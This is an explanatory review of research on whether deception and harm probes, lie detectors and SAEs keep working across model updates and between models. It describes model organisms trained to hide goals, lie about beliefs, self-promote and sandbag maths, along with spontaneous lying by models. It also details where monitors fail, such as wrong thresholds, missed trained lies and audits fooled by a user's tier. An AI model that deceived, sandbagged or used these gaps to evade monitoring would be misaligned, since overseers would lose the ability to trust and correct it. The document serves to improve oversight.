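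A model's representation of surface cues should survive further training fairly easily, since the successor receives the same words and is unlikely to stop distinguishing alarming ones. But the transferred probes scored at least 0.872 on XSTest, so they carried over more than the text classifier could learn. That advantage could come from the meanings of words and common phrases, which the model's activations already reflect, rather than from detecting harm. The text classifier starts with no knowledge of what words mean and learns from about 400 prompts.

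The false alarms suggest that the probes respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. At the default threshold, an estimated 50% chance that a prompt is unsafe, the base models' probes flagged 59 to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. They also flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of the benign but alarming prompts. Their AUC had barely changed, so much of this increase probably comes from a shift in the probes' scores. Anyone reusing a probe has to reset its threshold on the new model, and a new type of prompt can also require a reset. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones.

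### Small updates that do break probes

Losses were much larger in other experiments. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The others used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices and adds their effect to the existing weights. The LoRA updates trained the models to follow general instructions, behave more safely, or rewrite text without personal information.

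Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05. Quantisation alone caused a large drop in 1.9% of cases, and LoRA did in about 43%. When Duan applied the safety fine-tuning to a model already quantised to 4 bits, large drops followed in 54% of cases. The losses also depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. The table combines all the updates, including quantisation.

| Probe's target | Median AUC before update | Median change | Cases with a large drop |
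|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% |

The most stable probe in Duan's study used XSTest, which Tsatsos also used for fitting, so Tsatsos's results may come from a favourable case. The harmful-request probe, fitted on a different dataset, failed more than four times as often.

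Part of the difference between targets comes from how AUC behaves near 1. By the bell-curve formula, a probe at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its class separation for its AUC to fall by 0.05, while a probe at 0.848 has to lose only about 19%. This effect is probably too small to explain a sevenfold difference.

Probes refitted on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the models still contained most of the information the probes needed. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by realigning the updated model's activations with those the probe was fitted on, and this worked in all 111 cases that needed a repair. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead fit probes to the angles between each activation and the activations of a shared set of example prompts. They report that these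 probes hold up better after updates than standard probes.

### Frozen and refitted probes during reinforcement learning

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one helps separate two kinds of loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) made this comparison in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, using public checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, an open model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting text, and then asked for one name's task. The probe, which was unrelated to harm, had to identify that task from a pool of 25 using the activation at the last token.

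A probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from an accuracy of 0.864 to 0.714 during training. A probe refitted at each checkpoint started at the same accuracy and fell to 0.792. These figures are shares of correct answers, so they are not comparable with the AUCs above.

The refitted probe's loss of 0.072 measures how much harder the answer became to read with any probe of this kind. It does not prove that the model lost information, because a nonlinear probe or one on another layer might still find it. The remaining 0.078 of the frozen probe's loss comes from keeping the old weights. A rotation, a shift or a change of scale could have caused this part, and Ravulapalli and Chadha do not claim to separate these.

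The experiment follows a single training run. One passage of the paper reports no detectable trend for a refitted probe over the same kind of training, while another reports the fall to 0.792. This discrepancy is hard to resolve because the data behind these numbers are not in the public release.

In Tsatsos's preliminary run, the base model's probe changed by at most 0.002 in AUC on checkpoints trained only by reinforcement learning, because their activations had hardly moved. But the frozen probe on Olmo shows that reinforcement learning can change a model enough to matter. It is easy to check how far a particular run moves the activations, and this is more useful to know than the name of the training method. The two probes also differ in difficulty, since choosing among 25 tasks probably leaves less room for error than ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones.

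### Reading the text or the point where the answer forms

Whether a probe transfers also depends on the position of the token it reads. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, which had been fine-tuned on example dialogues and often trained further on preferences or rewards. The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. He fitted probes on the average over the text's tokens and on the prompt's last token, after the question, where the model is about to answer. He then tested each probe on the other version of the same model, rescaling each version's activations by its own averages and spreads so that the test ignored shifts and measured only whether the direction still worked.

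Over the text, transferring a probe reduced its separation (d′) by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe with a d′ of 2.5 (an AUC of 0.96), a loss of 0.15 lowers the AUC to 0.95, and a loss of 1 lowers it to 0.86.

Many of the text probes scored at the ceiling of the measure, where a probe can lose some of its fit without any visible effect. This was true of 89% of the values on textbook summaries and 67% on newspaper articles. The short chat messages are the best test because probes on them scored well below the ceiling. The largest loss for any model on these messages was 0.16.

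At the last token, probes fitted on the post-trained model also did worse than probes fitted on the base model, on at least one set of texts in four of the six families. Post-training had therefore moved the information at that token and, in some models, made it harder for probes to read.

Laubrock traced the change by copying activations from one version of a model into the other. In Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the base model's own answers separated human from AI textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43, while the fine-tuned version's d′ was −0.04, about chance. Copying the fine-tuned version's activations for the text into layer 16 of the base model left the base model's d′ at 0.43, but copying the fine-tuned activations for the question after the text lowered it to −0.42. By the middle of the network, the training had mostly changed how the model uses the text when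 processing the question, while a probe on the text's activations showed little difference.

Token position may explain some of the disagreement between the other studies. Tsatsos averaged over the last 8 tokens of the raw request, without the markers that normally surround a user's message. Duan read the last token of a prompt in the model's chat format, which is close to where the answer forms. But position cannot be the whole explanation, because Duan's XSTest probe was stable at that same token. Still, because of the difference in position, Tsatsos's results give little assurance about a probe that reads a chat model just before it replies.

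### Probes carried through pretraining

Pretraining changes a model much more than fine-tuning does, but a probe fitted partway through pretraining can still work on later checkpoints. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how well a model in training would do on benchmarks without running them. They fitted probes that use the model's activations on a question to predict whether it will answer correctly, then applied these probes to later checkpoints.

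On OLMo 3, a detector fitted on the checkpoint at 200,000 training steps had an AUC of 0.764 on that checkpoint and 0.751 on the last one. On Apertus, the AUC of a detector fitted at 400,000 steps fell from 0.781 to 0.743 at the final checkpoint, 2.2 million steps later. A detector fitted on that final checkpoint reached 0.786, which is 0.043 more than the reused one.

These detectors were small neural networks that read every layer, so their success is little evidence about linear probes. Linear probes fitted on OLMo 3 at 800,000 steps reached an average AUC of only 0.581 on that same checkpoint, which left almost no signal to transfer. A third design, which attached small trained matrices to the model's own weights, lost most of its signal as those weights changed. Its AUC fell from 0.674 to 0.568 between step 200,000 and the last checkpoint.

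Even the successful detectors may be stable partly because some questions are harder than others at every checkpoint. A detector that estimates difficulty from the wording would keep working without tracking the model at all. An experiment in the same paper gives some support for this. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, its average benchmark score fell from 0.498 to 0.292, but the detector's prediction fell only from 0.516 to 0.456.

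A probe fitted early in pretraining also cannot detect what the model has not yet learned. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed the name-and-task problem through the pretraining of Pythia-1.4B, fitting a new probe at each checkpoint. Accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last. A probe fitted only at the first checkpoint would have been trained on activations that barely contained the answer.

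### When fine-tuning changes the property itself

In the experiments so far, the correct label for each prompt mostly stayed the same while the model changed. When a probe reads what a model believes, the correct label can change with the model. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on synthetic documents to give them hidden behaviours, then trained them again to conceal those behaviours. The documents described invented companies and people as if they were real. To check for side effects, the researchers fitted linear probes for truth on the unmodified model, using unrelated factual statements, then applied them to statements about whether real and fictional entities exist.

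On Qwen3-14B, the probe's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after training on the documents, then rose to 0.75 after the concealment training. On Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.84 to 0.82 and then to 0.80 at the same two stages.

The probe may still have worked on Qwen despite the fall in AUC. The AUC compares the probe's scores with the facts, and the training had also changed the model's answers. The unmodified Qwen model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, and the fine-tuned one gave him 55%. A probe that accurately read the new model's beliefs would therefore have a lower AUC. Llama's answers drifted too, with the gap between the probabilities for real and fictional entities falling from 87 to 50 points, yet the probe's AUC hardly changed. Llama may still have represented the difference internally even though its answers reflected it less, or the probe may have been reading something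 other than belief.

Nutter and colleagues also tried training the update on the base model and then adding it to the chat model's weights. The old probe kept more of its accuracy on Qwen models made this way, scoring 0.75 after the first stage and 0.83 after the second, but these models also confused fiction with reality less. Testing the old probe on facts that the documents had no reason to affect, and that the model still answers correctly, can separate the two explanations. A fall in accuracy on those facts would point to the probe as the cause.

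## Lie detectors rebuilt for 31 models of different sizes

A probe trained on one model sometimes works on that model's successors. To cover many unrelated models, researchers usually keep the same method and training data but fit a new probe on each model. Whether this approach works equally well on small and very large models is an open question, which researchers have tested most widely for lie detection.

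### Training a probe on honest and dishonest answers

Researchers usually train these lie detectors without having the model tell real lies. They take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply in two conversations. The system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers record the activations at one layer and fit a linear probe to predict which instruction the model received. Because the reply is identical in both conversations, the probe can only learn how the instruction changed the activations.

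Researchers also cut the last five tokens or words of each statement. The training text then includes "The blue whale is the" but not "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't learn whether the fact is true. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research popularised this method in 2025, and later papers call the probe it produces the Apollo probe. The probe scores every token of a new reply and flags the reply if the average score exceeds a threshold.

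The wording of the two instructions matters more than any other part of the recipe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token choices. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUC, and the layer for 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions accounted for 71.0%. No single pair of instructions suited every kind of deception. Across ten test sets, the standard pair had an average AUC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results.

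For a follow-up-question probe, the researchers wait until the model has answered, ask it "Did you lie in the last message?", and fit the probe on the activation at its yes or no. The training examples come from models told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then keep denying it. Models that keep denying the lie answer "no", just as honest models do, so the probe cannot tell them apart by the answer alone.

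### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt both probes on open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The three researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, compared them with two detectors that use no activations:

- The unrelated-questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with its answer. For each one it records how much more probable "yes" was than "no", on a logarithmic scale. A small classifier then predicts from these 50 numbers whether the model had just lied.
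- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the model's written reasoning and its reply, without the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

For the test, Cooney and colleagues kept only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question again with one of 128 other prompts, of which 64 encouraged honesty and 64 encouraged lying through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its lie if challenged.

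Cooney and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag. Guessing gives 0.5, as with AUC, but unlike AUC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold. For the three trained detectors, they set the threshold so that each would flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. Spearman's correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table averages the paper's per-model results within the weakest and strongest groups of models.

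| Detector | 10 models with an index below 20 | 11 models with an index of 40 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Much of the judge's gain comes from three of the weaker models, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemma 3, which write no separate reasoning for it to read. The judge scored 0.53 to 0.60 on these models.

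Probe scores follow a model's capability more closely than its size. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B both have about 4 billion parameters, but the Apollo probe scored 0.64 on the older model and 0.89 on the newer one. It scored only 0.84 on Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. This trend doesn't guarantee a good detector on the next frontier model, since the follow-up probe reached just 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the set.

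Training data that improves a lie detector on one model can make it worse on a closely related one. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the Apollo probe's training data with more varied instruction pairs, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen3.5-27B. These are successive releases of the same size from the same developer. The general method carries over, but researchers still have to test it on each model using examples with known labels.

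### Which answers are really lies

Lie detectors are hard to test because researchers need to know which statements are lies. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. If researchers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green, the model lies only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or have learned to produce the words by reflex. A lie detector that doesn't flag the claim in either case is right, but the test counts it as a miss.

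Model organisms, which researchers train to have a known flaw, are less reliable as ground truth than they seem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found little evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Many were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it confessed to four hidden behaviours on 17.5 to 20% of the questions about them, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

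Proving what a model privately believes is also circular, because it is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can only build test cases from lies that some method already detects, and these may be easier to detect than the lies that matter.

To reduce the problem, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 organisms on Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which write out their reasoning. Some believe the user is a woman, or a man, but deny knowing it. Others invent citations, promote themselves, or deliberately fail maths questions asked in English. The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested whether the belief affected unrelated tasks, such as a French translation whose verb endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms used the hidden belief in 60% of such cases on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6.

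Every trained detector, although refitted on each organism, did much worse on these lies than on prompted ones. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up-question probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

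The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is what a detector gets if it flags 1% of honest answers and 5% of lies. Its AUC of 0.75 is not as bad, so part of the failure comes from its threshold. If the scores for lies and honest answers form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, which the follow-up probe nearly reached. Resetting the threshold would help the Apollo probe, but it would still miss many lies.

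The drop also has different causes for different detectors. Cooney and colleagues gave an unmodified Qwen3.5-27B a system prompt with the instructions of the gender organisms. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier performed at chance on this prompted model too, so they handle this kind of lie badly whether it comes from a prompt or from fine-tuning. The follow-up probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained one.

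The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the organisms. This score overstates how well the judge detects lies, because the researchers had kept only lies that show in the reasoning, which the judge reads.

### The weak hope, the strong hope and a corrected threshold

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector can be one auditing tool among several. A moderate signal is useful for this, even if the detector responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about beliefs, for example that a model has less than a 5% chance of believing that it has a certain goal. Such a claim could matter in a decision to release a model, but it needs far lower error rates. They conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak hope is still plausible.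 Their best trained detector on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies, the easier case.

Error rates are also easy to get wrong. Goldowsky-Dill and his colleagues reported that the Apollo probe detected at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. A reply's score is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of ordinary replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the probe's role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

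The two calculations can differ a lot when replies vary in length. Suppose 3 of 100 ordinary replies are 5 tokens long and score high, and the other 97 are 100 tokens long and score low. The short replies contribute about 0.15% of the tokens, so they hardly affect a threshold set on tokens, but all three would probably exceed it, making the real false alarm rate 3% instead of 1%. The correction does not affect the probe's AUC.

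### One dataset for nine models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026), from the non-profit AI safety organisation FAR.AI, addresses the label problem by using lies that anyone can verify from the text. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation (a "contextual falsehood") or, in some cases, a well-known fact. The labels do not depend on which model reads the transcript, so the same dataset can train a probe on any competent model, and only the activations have to be collected again for each model.

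About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the follow-up reply can each be honest or false, and the transcripts include all four combinations, so the probe cannot succeed by learning that "yes" means a lie. The researchers used another model to check the labels and estimated that 0.74% are wrong.

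The models were five sizes of Qwen3.5, three sizes of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. Four kinds of probe were trained on six layers of each model. The simplest fits a separate linear probe to each layer and averages the results, and has 24,582 weights for a model of width 4,096. The largest, called the axial probe, is a small transformer with 7.3 million weights that reads all six layers at every token of the last exchange.

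The training settings carried over well. The researchers chose them on the largest Qwen3.5, then repeated the search on Kimi K3 and the largest Nemotron-3. The original settings were the best or second best in seven of eight combinations of model and probe.

The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader could identify from the text alone. In one test, they kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that pushed it towards another answer. In another, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and a judge model without the same censorship rated the answers. On the political questions, all four probes had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. Detection on the exam questions was also weakest on the smallest models, and in the paper's separate tests on AI agents, every probe scored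 far lower on the smallest model of each family. Like Cooney and colleagues, the FAR.AI researchers found that the recipe works better on stronger models. Here, the smallest models' lack of ability seems a likely cause.

Tone might also explain the political result. False answers there tend to repeat an official position and truthful ones do not, so a probe could rank them on that basis without detecting any conflict with the model's beliefs.

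### Why the two studies disagree

FAR.AI reported that its probes also worked on seven of the UK institute's organisms. Each organism lied when it denied having its own hidden goal and told the truth when it denied having the others' goals. The researchers removed the written reasoning, asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers. The axial probe had an AUC of 0.997 on an eighth organism, which was FAR.AI's own, and a median AUC of 0.91 across all eight. Cooney and colleagues had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.65 for their best probe.

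The choice of measure explains part of the contrast. The proper figure to compare is the follow-up probe's median AUC of 0.75. At a threshold that flags 2% of honest denials, FAR.AI's axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, giving it a balanced accuracy of about 0.69. Its threshold also came from each organism's own honest answers, an advantage the UK probes did not have.

A gap remains in a closer comparison that uses honest answers to control questions as the negatives. Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUC of 0.94 for their axial probe in this comparison. They attribute between 0.09 and all of the 0.19 difference to the probe's design, because single-layer linear probes trained on their data reached only 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. They have not separated the other possible causes, which include the training data, the questions and the base model.

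That comparison favours the FAR.AI probe in two ways. First, the probe was applied to the denial with the organism's written reasoning, which openly states the hidden goal, still in the context. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, its median over the same seven organisms was 0.90. Second, the UK figures average organisms built on Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6, while FAR.AI used only those built on Qwen3.6. The gender beliefs were stronger in the Qwen3.6 organisms, which may make their lies easier to detect.

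Probe capacity seems to matter less when the researchers add the follow-up question. The averaged linear probes then had a median AUC of 0.90 across the eight organisms, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe, which has about 250 times as many weights. Broad training data, several layers and a direct question may therefore explain much of the improvement, but no experiment in the paper varies them one at a time on these organisms.

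A much simpler detector did equally well. It asks each model organism whether it responded truthfully, then uses only the probabilities of the possible answers to measure how strongly the organism leans towards admitting a lie. It had a median AUC of 0.91 and caught 39% of lies at the 2% threshold. It has no fitted weights, so using it on a new model only requires choosing a threshold.

The label problem remains for the organism that fails maths questions on purpose. The axial probe's AUC on its denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the organism failing a maths question. FAR.AI suggests that the organism may not believe it has the goal until it has just acted on it. Cooney and colleagues had counted this organism as well verified because, on 94% of new maths questions, it reasoned about underperforming. Both can be true if the belief is active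 during maths but not when someone merely asks about it. But explaining a probe's misses this way requires independent evidence about the belief, because otherwise no result could count against the probe.

FAR.AI built its own organism to have such a split. It secretly recommends a fictional cloud provider to users whom the system prompt marks as business customers, and behaves normally for users on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the organism's false denials to business customers. It flagged 2% of the denials when free-tier users asked about the goal, so an auditor who asked only as a free-tier user would have found almost nothing.

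### Lies that nobody asked for

Most training data for these probes consist of lies that a prompt requested or that researchers wrote, but a deployed model that deceives its users would do so unasked. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, July 2026) reported that a linear probe performed very differently in the two cases. The probe reads the middle layer at the last token of a reply and was trained on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers to the same question. Its overall AUC was 0.94 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B, but it flagged only 9% and 2%, respectively, of the deceptive answers that the models gave without being told to deceive.

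Poor thresholds explain only part of the failure. The researchers also measured how often the probe scored a deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same question. It did so nearly always for instructed lies but close to half the time for spontaneous ones, which is chance. The detector looked better on the larger model but was no better at catching spontaneous lies, which matter most.

The spontaneous samples were small, with 271 examples for the smaller model and 122 for the larger. Some of the labels are debatable. In one printed example, a logistics assistant must report on donation shipments after an audit found that explosives had passed through its checks. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer praise the system's record and then admit the failure. No probe can be expected to separate such pairs reliably.

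*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026), a single-author study of Llama-3.1-70B, found a milder result. A probe trained on instructed deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself. The probe trained on spontaneous deception lost almost no accuracy on instructed deception, where it scored 0.98. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of about 0.5, so they overlap but are far from identical. The 0.89 is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the token position that worked best.

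Luikham's scenarios gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a language model labelled the answers, agreeing with a human rater on 82 to 85% of a sample. The asymmetry was much larger for probes that also had to tell fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified at least 92% of each kind of instructed answer, while those trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Both studies suggest training on spontaneous lies where possible, though these are rare and hard to label.

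Some lies differ from honest answers only in what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Detectors built from role-played honest and deceptive characters mainly tracked the wording of a denial, so they had little basis for telling these lies from the honest replies.

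The researchers then built a direction for whether a model knows the answer. They contrasted questions that the model could answer with questions that nobody could, adding the same scripted denial after each. They rebuilt this direction on four models. It separated the denials after answerable questions from those after unanswerable ones on two models, did so narrowly on a third, and failed on the fourth. None of the six detectors that they tested at strict thresholds caught half of the lies on any of the four models while flagging 1% of the honest answers.

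## Probes and steering vectors moved between models by a linear map

Rebuilding a detector for each model takes new labelled examples, and reliable labels for lies are hard to get. Converting an existing probe, steering vector or SAE with a linear map requires no new labels, because the map needs only unlabelled text. But the converted tool depends on the map's quality, and a map that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate along the one direction a tool uses.

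### Fitting a pair of maps

Model stitching was originally a way to test whether two networks encode information similarly. Researchers run an input through the early layers of one network, convert the activation with a simple map, and feed the result into the later layers of the other. If the output is still good, the second network can use what the first one computed.

Chen and colleagues stitched pairs of models from the same family: Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small with GPT-2 medium, and Gemma-2 2B with Gemma-2 9B. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, so every token has an activation in both. The researchers matched a chosen layer of the small model to the layer of the large model whose activations had the strongest linear relationship with its own. For example, they matched layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B to layer 33 of Gemma-2 9B.

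If x is the small model's activation at a token and y is the large model's, the upward map estimates y as Ux + u, and the downward map estimates x as Vy + v. U and V are matrices, and u and v are offsets. Chen and colleagues fitted both maps together by minimising

L = ‖Ux + u − y‖² + ‖Vy + v − x‖² + α‖V(Ux + u) + v − x‖² + α‖U(Vy + v) + u − y‖²

where each squared distance is an average over coordinates. The first two terms measure how well each map imitates the other model's activations. The last two penalise a round trip that does not return to its starting point, so they push the maps to invert each other. The researchers set α to 1 and used activations from 180,000 documents of web text.

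The maps cannot invert each other exactly. An activation has 3,584 numbers in the 9B model and 2,304 in the 2B model, so mapping from the larger model to the smaller one discards information. The table shows the next-token prediction loss for each way of combining the models.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Start small, finish large | Start large, finish small | Small, up and back | Large, down and back |
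|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.62 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.53 | 2.66 |

None of the mixed models predicted text better than the small model alone. The mixture that feeds the small model's early layers into the large model's later layers came very close on GPT-2, but on Gemma-2 its loss was 0.76 higher than the small model's. Mapping the small model's activations into the large model's space and back recovers them almost perfectly, but the large model's later layers work less well on the mapped activations than on the large model's own.

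### Why probes and steering vectors convert differently

A steering vector δ is a change in an activation. Adding δ to the small model's activation x changes the mapped activation from Ux + u to U(x + δ) + u. The offset u cancels in the difference, so the steering vector for the large model is Uδ.

A probe computes a score, w·x + b, from the small model's activation. On the large model only y is available, so researchers first estimate x as Vy + v. The score becomes

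w·(Vy + v) + b = (Vᵀw)·y + (b + w·v)

and the converted probe has weights Vᵀw, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. The probe therefore uses the reverse map, from the new model back to the old one. If V exactly inverts U, this is the conversion that Lee and Kondor derived for models with identical outputs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, call the two conversions the steering law and the probe law.

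The two laws can give very different vectors. For example, between two models of width 2, the forward map might multiply the first coordinate by 3 and halve the second, so the reverse map divides the first by 3 and doubles the second. The direction (1, 1) then becomes (3, 0.5) as a steering vector and (0.33, 2) as a probe, and the angle between these is 71 degrees.

For example, a linear map from an old model to a new one might multiply the coordinate for one property by 3 and the coordinate for a second property by 0.5. A steering vector of (1, 1) then becomes (3, 0.5), because a push must be larger along the first coordinate to have the same meaning. A probe of (1, 1) becomes (0.33, 2), because it must give the first coordinate less weight. Adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 0.33 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. If researchers used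 (3, 0.5) as the probe by mistake, its score would be 9 times the old first coordinate plus a quarter of the old second one, so it would almost ignore the second property. The rules for moving steering vectors and probes give the same direction only when the map is a rotation, possibly with one overall change of scale.

### A small model's SAE in a larger model

An SAE uses both laws. Each encoder row works like a probe, since it determines when a feature fires, and each decoder column works like a steering vector, since the SAE adds it to the reconstruction. In the earlier notation, where f = ReLU(Ex + a) and x̂ = Df + b, the converted SAE has

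E′ = EV, a′ = a + Ev, D′ = UD, b′ = Ub + u.

Running the converted SAE is equivalent to mapping the large model's activation into the small model's space, applying the original SAE, and mapping the reconstruction back. Only the maps need training, and the conversion also works for TopK SAEs.

Converted SAEs perform poorly without further training. The table compares each small model's SAE with its converted version on the larger model. Added loss is the increase in next-token loss in a splice test.

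| Pair | Unexplained variance, original on small model | Unexplained variance, moved to large model | Added loss, original | Added loss, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2 2B, 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

For Gemma-2, the paper reports an unexplained variance of "0.21 to 0.42". The 0.21 is for the 2B model's SAE on the 2B model, and the 0.42 is for the same SAE after conversion to the 9B model, so the figures don't compare a native and a moved SAE on the same model. Chen and colleagues give no figure for an SAE trained on the 9B model, so it is unknown how much reconstruction quality is lost by moving an SAE instead of training one. Researchers could measure this loss using Gemma Scope, which includes SAEs for the 9B model.

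Part of the loss comes from a limit on rank. The converted SAE's reconstruction is its offset plus a combination of the columns of U, and U has only as many columns as the small model has dimensions. On Gemma-2 9B, the reconstructions therefore vary in at most 2,304 of the 3,584 dimensions. Chen and colleagues call this a partial explanation, and their stitching results suggest that it explains little of the loss for two of the pairs. Mapping the large model's activations down and back up has the same limit, but it raised the loss by only 0.04 on GPT-2 medium and 0.15 on Pythia-160M, while the moved SAEs raised it by 0.96 and 2.16. The limit may matter more on Gemma-2 9B, where the round trip added 0.30 and the moved SAE added 0.85. Another likely cause is that the SAE was trained on the small model's real activations and now receives approximations, whose errors can switch features on or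 off.

Some kinds of feature transfer more consistently than others. On GPT-2, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They labelled a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence, as a feature for the last comma in a list would, and semantic otherwise. They then measured how well each feature's contribution to the next-token prediction correlated between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. This pattern is less useful to auditors because features for deception or dangerous knowledge are semantic, and a good average is weak evidence that any particular one transferred well.

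The converted SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, an SAE that started from the converted weights reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights. This estimate includes the computation for the maps, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but assumes that researchers have already stored the activations.

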